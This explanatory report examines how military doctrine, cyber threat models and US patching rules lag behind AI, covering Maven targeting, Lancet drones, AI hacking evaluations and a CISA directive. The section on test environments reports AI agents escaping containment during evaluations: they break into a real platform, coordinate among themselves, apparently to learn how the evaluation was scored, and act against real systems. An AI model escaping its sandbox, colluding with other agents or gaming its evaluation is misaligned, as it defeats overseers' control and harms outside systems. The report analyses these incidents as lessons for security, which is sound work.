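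Ukrainian equipment has spread abroad more easily than Ukrainian training. SkyFall, a Ukrainian maker of fibre-optic drones, and its British partner won the first phase of an American drone competition with 99.3 points out of 100, more than ten points ahead of the runner-up. But the US Army's new course on small drones lasts three weeks and the Marine Corps's courses last two to fifteen days, while Ukrainian pilots need three months of training. Ruzic doubts that another country could copy the whole Ukrainian system, because people accept its risks only when their country's survival is at stake. He thinks others could copy parts of it, such as placing engineers with combat units.

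### Russia's answer

Russia also uses feedback from operators to improve its drones. The Lancet is a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. When operators report that it lacks range or explosive power, or that its signals are vulnerable, engineers at its manufacturer, ZALA, respond within weeks. By early 2026 they had improved its antennas, warhead and video link. A companion reconnaissance drone now detects and tracks targets automatically. Russian specialists also examined captured Bumblebee drones. They praised the components and warned that the technology would prove effective, so Ukraine could not expect its advantage to last.

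Ruzic uses the Lancet to argue that scarcity can make an army more dangerous. Open-source trackers recorded about 2,800 Lancet strikes up to mid-2024, and each drone cost $30,000 to $35,000. Russia claims that 77.7 per cent hit their targets. Outsiders cannot easily check that rate because an army has little reason to publish video of its misses. Ruzic acknowledges that secrecy hides how often the drones fail.

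His argument about cost holds despite the doubt about the hit rate. At the claimed rate, a hit costs Russia about $39,000 to $45,000. If the true rate were half as high, a hit would cost $77,000 to $90,000, which is still little compared with a radar or an air-defence launcher worth several million. The figures are much less useful for judging AI, because they do not separate strikes in which software tracked the target from those in which a person did.

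Ruzic describes three models of how states buy military AI. In the Western model, which he calls compliance-optimised, officials try to remove risk through tests, audits and certification before anything reaches the troops, and a programme typically takes five to ten years. In Russia's battlefield-validated model, the army fields a weapon early and corrects it in combat, but reliability is poor and there is little human review. In China's model, which he calls systematically extractive, the state draws on commercial firms for technology, sets technical standards itself and funds AI whether or not there is a war. He does not treat Ukraine as a fourth model, because its arrangements are a response to an emergency.

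Ruzic's comparison is lopsided. It sets one successful Russian weapon against Western procurement as a whole, and he acknowledges that he infers the Chinese model from exercises and published writings. Those writings include Wang Ronghui's 2023 and 2025 pieces in the *PLA Daily*, the Chinese army's newspaper, on "dissipative warfare", which means disrupting an opponent faster than its review procedures can respond. They bear on doctrine lag because, on Ruzic's reading, Wang treats the time that Western forces spend on human review as an opening for attack.

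Ruzic also presents Replicator, an American programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, as a model of speed. Steckler reports that by the August 2025 deadline the armed forces had received only hundreds of drones, most of them Switchblades at about $100,000 each, and no guidance on how to use them. LUCAS, a cheap attack drone that an American firm copied from Iran's Shahed, is a better example of speed. The firm, which may have only fifteen employees, won its contract in the summer of 2025, and the drone was flying in combat less than a year later.

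### A year of American orders

The American sequence began in January 2026 with the Pentagon's *AI Acceleration Strategy*. According to Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, the strategy required the department to adopt frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models available, within 30 days of their release, but left how to do so for later guidance. It also created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements that are not set by statute. The board cannot waive the testing of weapons under realistic combat conditions, because a federal statute requires it.

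Thirty days is a demanding pace. Between September 2024 and June 2026, a new model set the record on Epoch AI's index every seven or eight weeks on average. Testers who spent the full thirty days on one record-setting model would have about three weeks before the next arrived, and would also have other suppliers' models to test.

American strikes on Iran began at the end of February. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Anthropic's model Claude inside Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting platform. Kane and Chaudhry report that the command generated and ranked about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) gives the same number, but for targets that American forces hit in that time. After 38 days, American forces had carried out 13,000 strikes.

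That is an average of about 340 a day. Steckler cites an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, who said image-recognition software had raised the number of targets the military could process each day from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and adding Claude had raised it to 5,000. On those figures, American forces struck targets at about 7 per cent of the rate at which they could process them. Something other than processing must have limited the campaign, perhaps aircraft, munitions, commanders' approval or a shortage of targets worth hitting. Steckler adds that the faster strikes did not bring strategic success.

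Maven also changed how headquarters work. Commanders used to consult eight or nine separate systems, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. With Maven they can identify a target, choose the forces to attack it and order the strike in one system. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes an earlier demonstration in which an army corps used Maven to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. Such a headquarters has to decide what the other 1,980 people should do and who checks the work of the remaining 20.

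The Pentagon gave Maven a more permanent status only after it was widely used. In March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote in a memo that making Maven a "program of record" would secure stable funding. By then every regional command was using it, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

On 1 May, after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on the use of Claude, the Pentagon increased the number of AI suppliers authorised for its most secret networks from one to eight. On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which told military and intelligence agencies to speed up their use of AI and revise their rules for it. The Pentagon then missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in mid-August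 that the Pentagon had not commented on their status.

The Pentagon's "Mean Time to Effect" reduces this concern with speed to one number. Taken literally, it is the average time from a starting point, such as the release of a model or a request from a unit, to a useful result in operations. One slow project can distort this average. If five projects take 20, 25, 30, 35 and 390 days, the mean is 100 days, although four took five weeks or less. The measure also covers only the time to the first useful result, so a system can score well before anybody has written rules for it. Ruzic proposes instead measuring the mean time to adapt after the enemy finds a countermeasure, which would require an army to keep improving to score well.

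### Which American rules changed?

The Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine in April 2026, a few weeks after the strikes on Iran began. The new edition gives AI a larger part in selecting targets, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026). The Pentagon has not released the text, and the latest public edition dates from 2018. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a post on the blog of the software vendor SoftwareSeni, describes commanders who supervise AI recommendations and may have only seconds to veto one. Outsiders cannot check that description against the text, but it matches a fear that critics raised at a hearing in Washington in September (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

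The new edition's delay depends on the starting date. Project Maven began in 2017, so the first image-recognition tools were about nine years old when the Pentagon approved the doctrine. Frontier models were added to Maven recently, so the delay measured from that point is much shorter.

The main rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. It applies to weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, a definition the Federation of American Scientists quoted when the first version appeared in November 2012. The Pentagon next updated the directive in January 2023 (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). NSPM-11 ordered another update within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and annual reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes this as the directive's first fixed revision cycle.

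If each annual review led to a new text after 90 days of drafting, the rules would be nine months old on average. With ten years between editions, their average age is more than five years, even if drafting takes no time. But officials can review a directive without changing it. The Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies this directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), and it is unclear whether it met the September deadline. Senator Gallego (2026) had questioned in a letter whether 90 days was enough time to analyse the risks to American troops.

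A faster cycle would not fix the more basic problem of what the directive covers. Maven recommends targets and a person orders the strike, so it falls outside the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, however little time the person spends on each recommendation. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* adds that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon. The directive, the best-known rule on military autonomy, therefore hardly applies to the most visible American use of AI in 2026. The CSIS study proposes treating the whole chain of software from sensor to strike as a weapon system in its own right.

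Legal review has changed less. Liang reports that on 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The order changed the contracts, but NSPM-11 contains no new procedure for the lawyers who review weapons or strikes, and Kane and Chaudhry found that the Pentagon had not expanded its legal capacity to match the seven new suppliers.

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law that specifies what the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires, including a way to intervene and a record of why a system selected its targets. The draft would also write the existing review of autonomous weapons into law, which would put it outside the Barrier Removal Board's authority. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon's discretion.

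The January strategy requires the Pentagon to deploy new models within 30 days. Kane and Chaudhry attribute this rule to NSPM-11, but the public text of that White House memorandum sets no such limit. It calls for frontier models "without delay" and gives officials 120 days to revise their purchasing procedures. It also sets a deadline of 120 days, or 3 October, for a training curriculum and for standard methods of test and evaluation, which means finding out what a system does reliably and how it fails.

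Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that the department's chief information officer signed guidance on the subject on 31 August and that it took effect on 8 September. Programmers elsewhere had already been using AI assistants for years, so most of the lag came before the guidance was signed.

The body that might write future doctrine for drones is new. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Senate committee had proposed a similar command in June and wanted it to develop doctrine as well as train forces. Two months after Hegseth's announcement, officials were still setting deadlines for establishing the command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

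### Steckler's eight bottlenecks

Steckler sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight groups, using autonomous drones as his test case. He served as an army aviation officer, and he interviewed people in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian forces, defence companies and universities. He then considers which obstacles the United States would overcome if it fought a major war against an opponent such as China. His answers are judgements, and he does not estimate how many months of delay each obstacle causes.

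| Bottleneck | One of Steckler's examples | In a major war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Small drones cannot carry the computers and batteries that the best models need | The hardest would remain |
| Cultural inertia | Army aviators treated drones as helpers for helicopters | Would cause trouble early, then fade |
| Bureaucratic processes | One office managed the Switchblade's airframe and another its munition | Would speed up |
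| Political obstacles | Congress has repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an old drone | Among the first to fall |
| Industrial challenges | American drone makers depend on Chinese batteries and rare earths | The hardest would remain |
| Testing and evaluation | An unmanned helicopter flew in 2013 but got clearance for operations only in 2019 | Would speed up, down to a minimum of safety |
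| Integration | In 2024 a warship's captain put off an AI update because he was unsure about using it in combat | Would remain difficult |
| Oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan in the late 2010s could wait an hour for permission to fire | Would ease, but people would still approve the use of force |

Integration matters most for doctrine because it includes training, organisation and instructions for use. Steckler uses F-16 fighters to illustrate that integration delays persist even in a war for national survival. The United States agreed in May 2023 to send the aircraft to Ukraine, and some of Ukraine's best pilots began training soon afterwards. The first aircraft arrived in August 2024, and several more months passed before Ukraine could fly them consistently. Limited wars create even less pressure to adapt. In Iraq and Afghanistan, the US Army and Marine Corps took several years to start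 serious work on new counterinsurgency doctrine.

Steckler's fullest case comes from his own branch, army aviation. In Iraq in 2006, army aviators paired armed helicopters with drones and, according to a brigade commander, raised the success rate of their missions from 80 to as much as 95 per cent. In 2014 the army began putting Apache helicopters and an ageing drone called the Shadow under one command. The Shadow took a long time to launch and could not fly in weather that an Apache could handle. Units began leaving it behind when they deployed, but officers who reported success did well. In 2021 the army named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the pairing, which lasted until 2025. Judged by its organisation charts alone, the army would have seemed to have adapted to drones in 2014.

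Drone operators in the US Army are enlisted soldiers who are paid less than helicopter pilots, and Steckler thinks this undervalues their expertise. Their position also fits Rosen's theory that a new way of fighting spreads slowly when it offers ambitious officers no route to high command. The LUCAS program moved quickly, which shows that the US military is not always as slow as the army was with the Shadow, though a service can buy an attack drone without changing anybody's career.

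### The cases on the five stages

The table maps four changes onto the stages from recognition to practice. No audit shows whether any of them has completed the last stage, so the bottom row gives the best available evidence of what people do.

| Stage | Ukraine: AI-guided drones | Russia: Lancet | US: AI-supported targeting | US: autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise | Front-line units ahead of senior leaders | Operators' reports to the maker | 2017, when Project Maven began | 2012, in the first directive |
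| Decide | No single dated order | Manufacturer and operators, within weeks | January 2026 strategy | Latest order on 5 June 2026 |
| Write | Approval in as little as two weeks, but no dated manual | No dated manual | April 2026, unpublished | Update due 3 September 2026 |
| Build capacity | More than 50,000 drone pilots trained in 2025 | Upgrades still continuing in early 2026 | Maven in every regional command by March 2026 | Testing methods due 3 October 2026 |
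| Change practice | More than 1,000 Bumblebee flights by spring 2025 | About 2,800 strikes by mid-2024 | 13,000 strikes in 38 days from the end of February 2026 | No frontier model publicly known to be in use |

Ukraine and Russia got faster at developing new equipment in response to problems at the front. American targeting also changed in practice before the Pentagon approved the doctrine for it, so the American case looks more like the Ukrainian one than Washington's many orders would suggest. Unlike Ukraine, though, the United States had a headquarters that could issue a common text within weeks of the first strikes, whether or not troops had time to learn it.

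The weak point on the American side is testing capacity. In May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its main testing office by nearly 74 per cent and its budget by 80 per cent. Liang reports that the department's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, although the Senate committee wants the office to test autonomous weapons against opponents who adapt.

Pentagon officials wrote Directive 3000.09 in 2012, before anyone had fielded fully autonomous weapons on a large scale. Its rules can still go out of date before such weapons become common. If the Pentagon issued the latest update on time, the first annual review is due in September 2027.

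## Why do threat models keep describing earlier AI systems?

Like Directive 3000.09, a security policy can go out of date when the threat model behind it does. A threat model answers five questions. The table shows how a hypothetical hospital might have answered them in 2024 and how AI has changed each answer since.

| Question | The hospital's answer in 2024 | What AI changes |
|---|---|---|
| What needs protection? | Patient records, and the systems the wards depend on | Little, though AI tools with access to the records join the list |
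| From whom? | Criminals who want a ransom, and curious staff | Little, except that the hospital's own AI agents may exceed their instructions |
| How skilled are they? | Few criminals can break into a well-kept network | A model can supply much of the skill |
| What does an attack cost them? | Weeks of specialists' time | Possibly a few hundred dollars of computing |
| How fast do they work? | Weeks pass between news of a flaw and an attack on it | Days or hours may be enough |

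The last three answers become outdated fastest. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises organisations on cyber security, does not expect attackers' goals to change much. But AI is highly likely to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency, according to the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026).

A threat model can hide such changes if it is organised around types of attacker. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Frontier AI Reshapes System-Level Security Risk Dynamics in Critical Infrastructure* that naming the attacker helps to rank threats but does not capture how AI expands what that attacker can do. The wording of the hospital's entry for "criminals" can stay correct even as the criminals become far more capable.

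Defenders also assume things about themselves, such as that their staff will have time to think. In an example from Thapa and colleagues, an attacker tampers with a document that a power-grid operator's AI assistant consults. The assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action, and an operator who is short of time accepts it. This attack would fall under data poisoning and several other headings in a conventional list of attack types, but those headings would not show how the harm spread to neighbouring systems.

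The entry on skill depends on which models attackers can obtain. In mid-2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months for most of 2025. An organisation that hears of a dangerous but restricted model might therefore have half a year before anyone can download an equivalent. AISI cautioned that the figure cannot be used to predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps in capability.

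### How far ahead was Mythos?

The jump AISI had in mind came partly from Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic at first gave the model only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software before attackers had anything similar. Two months later, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence. It separated two skills an attacker needs: finding a software flaw and exploiting it (building something that takes advantage of the flaw).

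Epoch AI measured exploitation by merging about fifteen benchmarks into one index, then compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

Models already scored at or near the maximum on every benchmark for finding vulnerabilities, so the reviewers instead counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 organisations had made public. The count was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. Spending on the search rose at the same time, with Anthropic's programme alone offering up to $100 million in credits, so the increase does not show that Mythos Preview was better at finding vulnerabilities than earlier models. A fair test would give an older model the same budget.

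The closest thing to such a test involved curl, widely used software that its maintainers had reportedly already searched for flaws with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it. Epoch AI concluded that the model's practical gain in finding flaws was unclear, and that its advantage probably lay in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. The hospital's entry on speed therefore needs revising most urgently, because attackers can exploit a known flaw sooner whether or not there are many more unknown ones to find.

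### From a weak network to a hardened one

AISI measures a broader skill by placing models in simulated company networks and telling them to take control. The first one a model completed was The Last Ones, which requires a 32-step attack that AISI thought would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. But the network was small and weakly defended, nobody was watching it, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

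The institute then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. On 1 December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two OpenAI models had compromised it without human help. Unlike earlier networks, Zero Energy had no planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that his staff had expected the network to hold for much longer.

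AISI tested the models without the safeguards that restrict public users, which made their task easier. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists other conditions that helped them. The network's machines had automatic protection, but no security staff or AI system responded to the intrusion. One important Windows protection was off because it worked badly in the simulation. The software lacked fixes from September 2026 onwards, and a misconfigured router gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. The network was also small and, unlike almost any real company's, had no cloud services or real users. However, AISI noted that better tools, a larger budget or a human guide could have improved the models' results.

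The test therefore justifies new entries for skill and cost on an unmonitored network. It is weaker evidence about a network with an alert security team, which might notice an intruder during a 15-hour attack. The test also shows the risk of relying on good design. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as a network with its own threat model and a reviewed security design, but the review did not prevent the router error.

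Results on real products are more mixed. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category.

### Why do the old entries stay?

Many organisations revise their threat models on a fixed schedule, and forecasts can go out of date between reviews. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that AI models could complete was doubling every eight months. Three months later it put the figure at 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and the next models exceeded that trend too. A company that based its annual threat model on the first estimate would have planned for tasks 2.8 times as long after a year, rather than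 the 5.9 times implied by the second.

Some security teams wait for incidents before they change anything, and in 2026 the incidents came late. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform cyber operations within months. On 22 September, software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). On 3 November there was still no matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

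These statements do not contradict one another, because they concern slightly different things. But a team that insisted on evidence from real attacks would have had little from the NCSC until late November, more than seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The agency said then that the rise had begun about two months earlier. Victims have to notice an attack, report it and work out that AI was involved, and each step takes time.

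Benchmarks can mislead when models approach the highest possible score. About 5 per cent of the tasks in CyberGym, a test based on past vulnerabilities, have descriptions too vague to solve, so Epoch AI treated 95 per cent as the maximum. A model that scores 93 per cent may be much weaker than one that scores 95. Many of the benchmarks first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 had this problem, and the gap between the two models became clear only on newer, harder tests. Test networks have the same problem. AISI warned in April that undefended networks would soon be no use for distinguishing between the best models. The replacement test took five months to build, and GPT-6.2 Astra already does so well on it that a better model could not show a higher success rate.

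Finally, people discount a company's warnings about a product it is selling. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted an expert who thought the announcement "smells overhyped", partly because outsiders could not test the model. The technology journalist Tom Quinn read AISI's April evaluation as inconclusive about a "much-hyped" model. His reading fairly summarised what AISI knew about Mythos Preview, but a hospital that took it as reassurance about AI in general would have been wrong by November, when a different company's model broke into the hardened network. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, disagreed with the sceptics, writing that people "were warned, but refused to believe".

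### Does a vague hint still buy time?

When researchers find a security flaw in software, they usually tell the maintainers privately and agree to an embargo, a period of silence while the maintainers prepare a fix. Many researchers set a 90-day limit, after which they publish. Both sides assume that outsiders will learn little in the meantime, even if a clue becomes public. In open-source projects clues are hard to avoid, because anyone can read the fix in the code before the new version reaches users.

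The computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy argued in 2026 that this assumption no longer holds. AI agents can turn such clues into working attacks, so embargoes protect users less and projects need to release fixes faster, according to the summary of his article in InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026).

Suppose a researcher reports a flaw on day 0. The maintainers publish a correction to the code on day 20 and release the new version on day 50, and most users have it by day 60. If an attacker needs 60 days to work out what the correction was for and build an attack, the attack will be ready on day 80, when few users are still vulnerable. If the attacker has an AI agent that can do this in two days, the attack will be ready on day 22, and users will be exposed for 38 days. All of this happens within the 90-day embargo, and extending it would not help because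 the attacker starts work when the correction is published. The maintainers would have to shorten the 40 days between publishing the correction and most users installing it.

The Firefox experiment, in which a model worked from fixes that users did not yet have, supports Madhavapeddy's view, but the failure with Chrome suggests that the old assumption still holds in some cases. An embargo also still works if no clue leaks. But clues are becoming more common, as each public fix gives attackers something to study. Martin reported that Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in November that the project behind Linux, the open-source operating system, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month, or over 30 a day.

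So far this seems to be a smaller problem than old, unfixed flaws. The attacks that the NCSC described in November exploited no new weaknesses. Governments have still begun to shorten their deadlines for installing fixes, as the 2026 patching directive did.

### Will a test environment contain the agent?

Testers who let a model attack a simulated network usually assume it will stay inside. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a real platform where people share AI models. METR (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation. OpenAI stated that its stronger model Astra, then unreleased, was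 not involved, so the containment failed against agents less capable than a model the company already had.

A threat model for a test usually lists outsiders who might steal the model or the results. OpenAI's left out the agent being tested, and Google, Anthropic and Meta made the same omission. Martin reported that their models also reached real systems during evaluations over the summer, mostly by basic means.

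Researchers had already published reasons to add the entry. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February that models increasingly exploited loopholes in evaluations. In March, AISI released a benchmark for measuring whether agents could break out of their test environments. In April, AISI described an agent that had identified the institute by name from inside a test environment and inferred who was operating it.

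Yet the institute had an incident of its own. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it had given agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. In a small number of runs, the agents used that access to act against real systems. Stronger containment would not have blocked access that the testers had granted on purpose, relying on the agents to keep to the task.

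After reporting the incident in August, AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. It tightened control of internet access, began monitoring evaluations as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. By 1 October it could resume most of its testing. About six months had passed since its benchmark on breakouts, but the changes took less than two months. Most of the delay came before anyone decided to act, even though the institute's researchers had studied the danger.

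### Threat models that exaggerate

A threat model can also include abilities that attackers do not have. Developers have a commercial reason to make their models sound powerful, and CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* notes that their announcements of autonomous hacking have fuelled speculation. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin answered critics who thought his video on Mythos too alarmist, and put the chance that people had overstated its abilities at 50 per cent.

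Some sceptics had good evidence. Epoch AI found that early comparisons between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had used an unfinished version of Mythos, which was close to GPT-5.5 in capability. The version Anthropic gave its partners was much stronger. Both sides could cite real test results and still disagree, because they were describing different models with the same name.

An exaggerated threat model wastes money and attention. If the hospital decides that every criminal can now invent attacks nobody has seen before, it may buy elaborate defences and neglect its passwords and overdue updates. But according to Martin, the NCSC said that the AI tools used in the autumn attacks gave the attackers no capability that a typical attacker lacked, though they made the attacks faster and cheaper. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands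 a response* (2026) declared that AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". Even then, the hospital could keep its existing list of weaknesses, but it had reason to expect attackers to try more of them, and sooner.

The hospital could guard against both errors by recording a test's conditions in the threat model entry that relies on it. If the entry reads "In November 2026 a model broke into a hardened network for $168, with its safeguards off and nobody defending", staff know to look next for results from the same test with defenders present. An entry such as "AI can break into any network" is too broad for them to check.

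## How quickly did patching rules change after AI learned to hack?

The US government's rules for fixing vulnerabilities are a useful test of doctrine lag because almost every step has a public date. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sets these rules through binding operational directives, which federal civilian agencies must follow. The directives do not cover national security systems or certain Pentagon and intelligence agency systems. On 10 June 2026, nine weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04 (BOD 26-04), which gave agencies three days to fix the most dangerous flaws.

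### The old deadlines

A 2015 directive gave agencies 30 days to fix critical vulnerabilities on internet-facing systems. CISA's *BOD 19-02* replaced it in 2019, allowing 15 days for flaws rated "critical" and 30 days for those rated "high". The ratings came from a severity score that reflects how much damage a flaw could do and how easily someone could exploit it, but not whether anyone is exploiting it.

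CISA's *BOD 22-01* filled that gap in November 2021 by setting up the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a list of flaws that attackers have already used. Agencies had two weeks to fix each flaw, or six months if its identifier dated from before 2021. CISA gave no waivers, so an agency that could not fix a system in time had to take it off the network. But SecurityWeek noted that the directive did not penalise agencies that missed a deadline.

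From 2015 to 2026, CISA rewrote these rules about once every 44 months. On a fixed cycle of that length, drafting would start an average of 22 months after a new capability appeared. BOD 26-04 came out two months after Mythos Preview, so CISA did not wait for a scheduled review.

### From announcement to deadline

Anthropic announced its Mythos model on 7 April in *Project Glasswing* (2026), which warned that similar capabilities would soon spread. By 1 May, CISA's acting head and the national cyber director were discussing a three-day deadline for patching exploited flaws, according to a Reuters report carried by Insurance Journal (2026). Reuters's sources said officials were worried about tools such as Mythos. In mid-May, *AI-Driven Cyber Threats Push Federal Agencies Toward Faster Vulnerability Patching* (Smith, 2026) reported that several recent entries in CISA's catalogue already had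 three-day deadlines. CISA could set these before it had a new rule because the 2021 directive let it shorten the usual two weeks in cases of grave risk.

President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), signed on 2 June, gave CISA 30 days to issue directives that would speed up the defence of civilian systems. CISA took eight days, so its staff had probably done most of the drafting before the president signed the order.

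| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since 7 April | Stage of the lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | 0 | Start |
| 1 May | Reuters reports talks about a three-day deadline | 24 | Recognise, at the latest |
| 2 June | The president orders new directives | 56 | Decide |
| 10 June | CISA issues BOD 26-04 | 64 | Write |
| 7 August | Agencies must have updated their own policies | 122 | Build capacity, in part |
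| 7 December | Agencies must meet the new deadlines | 244 | Change practice, if they comply |

The lag was therefore 64 days to the new rule and 244 days to the date agencies must follow it. Almost three-quarters of the 244 days came after CISA had finished writing the rule. The full lag will be longer if agencies miss the deadlines.

The length of the lag depends on the start date. Anthropic's partners had already used the model for several weeks by 7 April, so counting from their first use would lengthen the lag slightly. The count could also start when anyone could download a comparable model. If AISI's gap of four to seven months held for Mythos Preview, that would be between early August and early November. In that case, CISA wrote the rule two to five months before agencies needed it, but they did not have to follow it until one to four months after they needed it.

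### How the new rule sets a deadline

Agencies used to look up a severity score or a catalogue entry. Now they need the answers to four questions about each flaw on each system:

- Can strangers reach the system over a public network?
- Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities?
- Can an attacker reliably automate the whole attack, from finding a target to breaking in?
- Would the attacker gain total control of the software, or only partial control?

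CISA publishes its answers to the last three questions for every catalogued flaw, exploited or not, according to its *BOD 26-04* (2026). So each agency only has to judge whether its own system is exposed. CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE* gives the deadline for each of the 16 possible combinations of answers, which fall into four classes.

| Answers | Deadline |
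|---|---|
| Any three or all four of exposed, exploited, automatable and total control | 3 days |
| Exploited, with at most one of the others; or exposed and either automatable or total control | 14 days |
| Exposed only; automatable only; or automatable and total control | 60 days |
| Total control only; or none of the four | The system's next major upgrade or rebuild |

If attackers have exploited a three-day flaw and it gives them total control, the agency must also do "forensic triage", a check for signs that someone broke in before the fix. A fix stops new intruders but does not remove one who is already inside. In *CISA BOD 26-04*, the security company InfusionPoints advises agencies to identify the affected systems and preserve evidence, then patch, analyse what they find and decide whether to escalate.

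Suppose researchers find a flaw in the web server behind a benefits agency's public application form, and CISA knows of no attacks that use it. The agency has three days to fix the flaw because the server is exposed to the internet and a script can find such servers and take complete control of them. It does not have to do a forensic check. The 2019 directive would have given the agency 15 days for a critical flaw. The 2021 directive would not have applied until someone used the flaw in an attack.

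The agency can extend the deadline to 60 days by taking the server off the internet. But if attackers then use the flaw elsewhere and CISA adds it to the catalogue, the deadline returns to three days, even for the disconnected server, and the agency must do the forensic check.

Now suppose the agency's payroll database, on an internal network, has a flaw that also gives an attacker total control. Each attack would have to be tailored by hand, and CISA knows of no such attacks. The agency can leave the flaw until it next rebuilds the system, perhaps years later. If attackers start using the flaw, the agency has 14 days to fix it. If somebody also finds a reliable way to automate the attack, the agency has three days and must do the forensic check.

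### Will three-day deadlines be rare?

CISA tested the rule on one large agency's records before issuing it. Only 1 per cent of vulnerabilities fell into the three-day class, while 60 per cent could wait for the next system upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. The security company Tenable explains that these are shares of vulnerability instances, so a single flaw on 500 machines counts 500 times.

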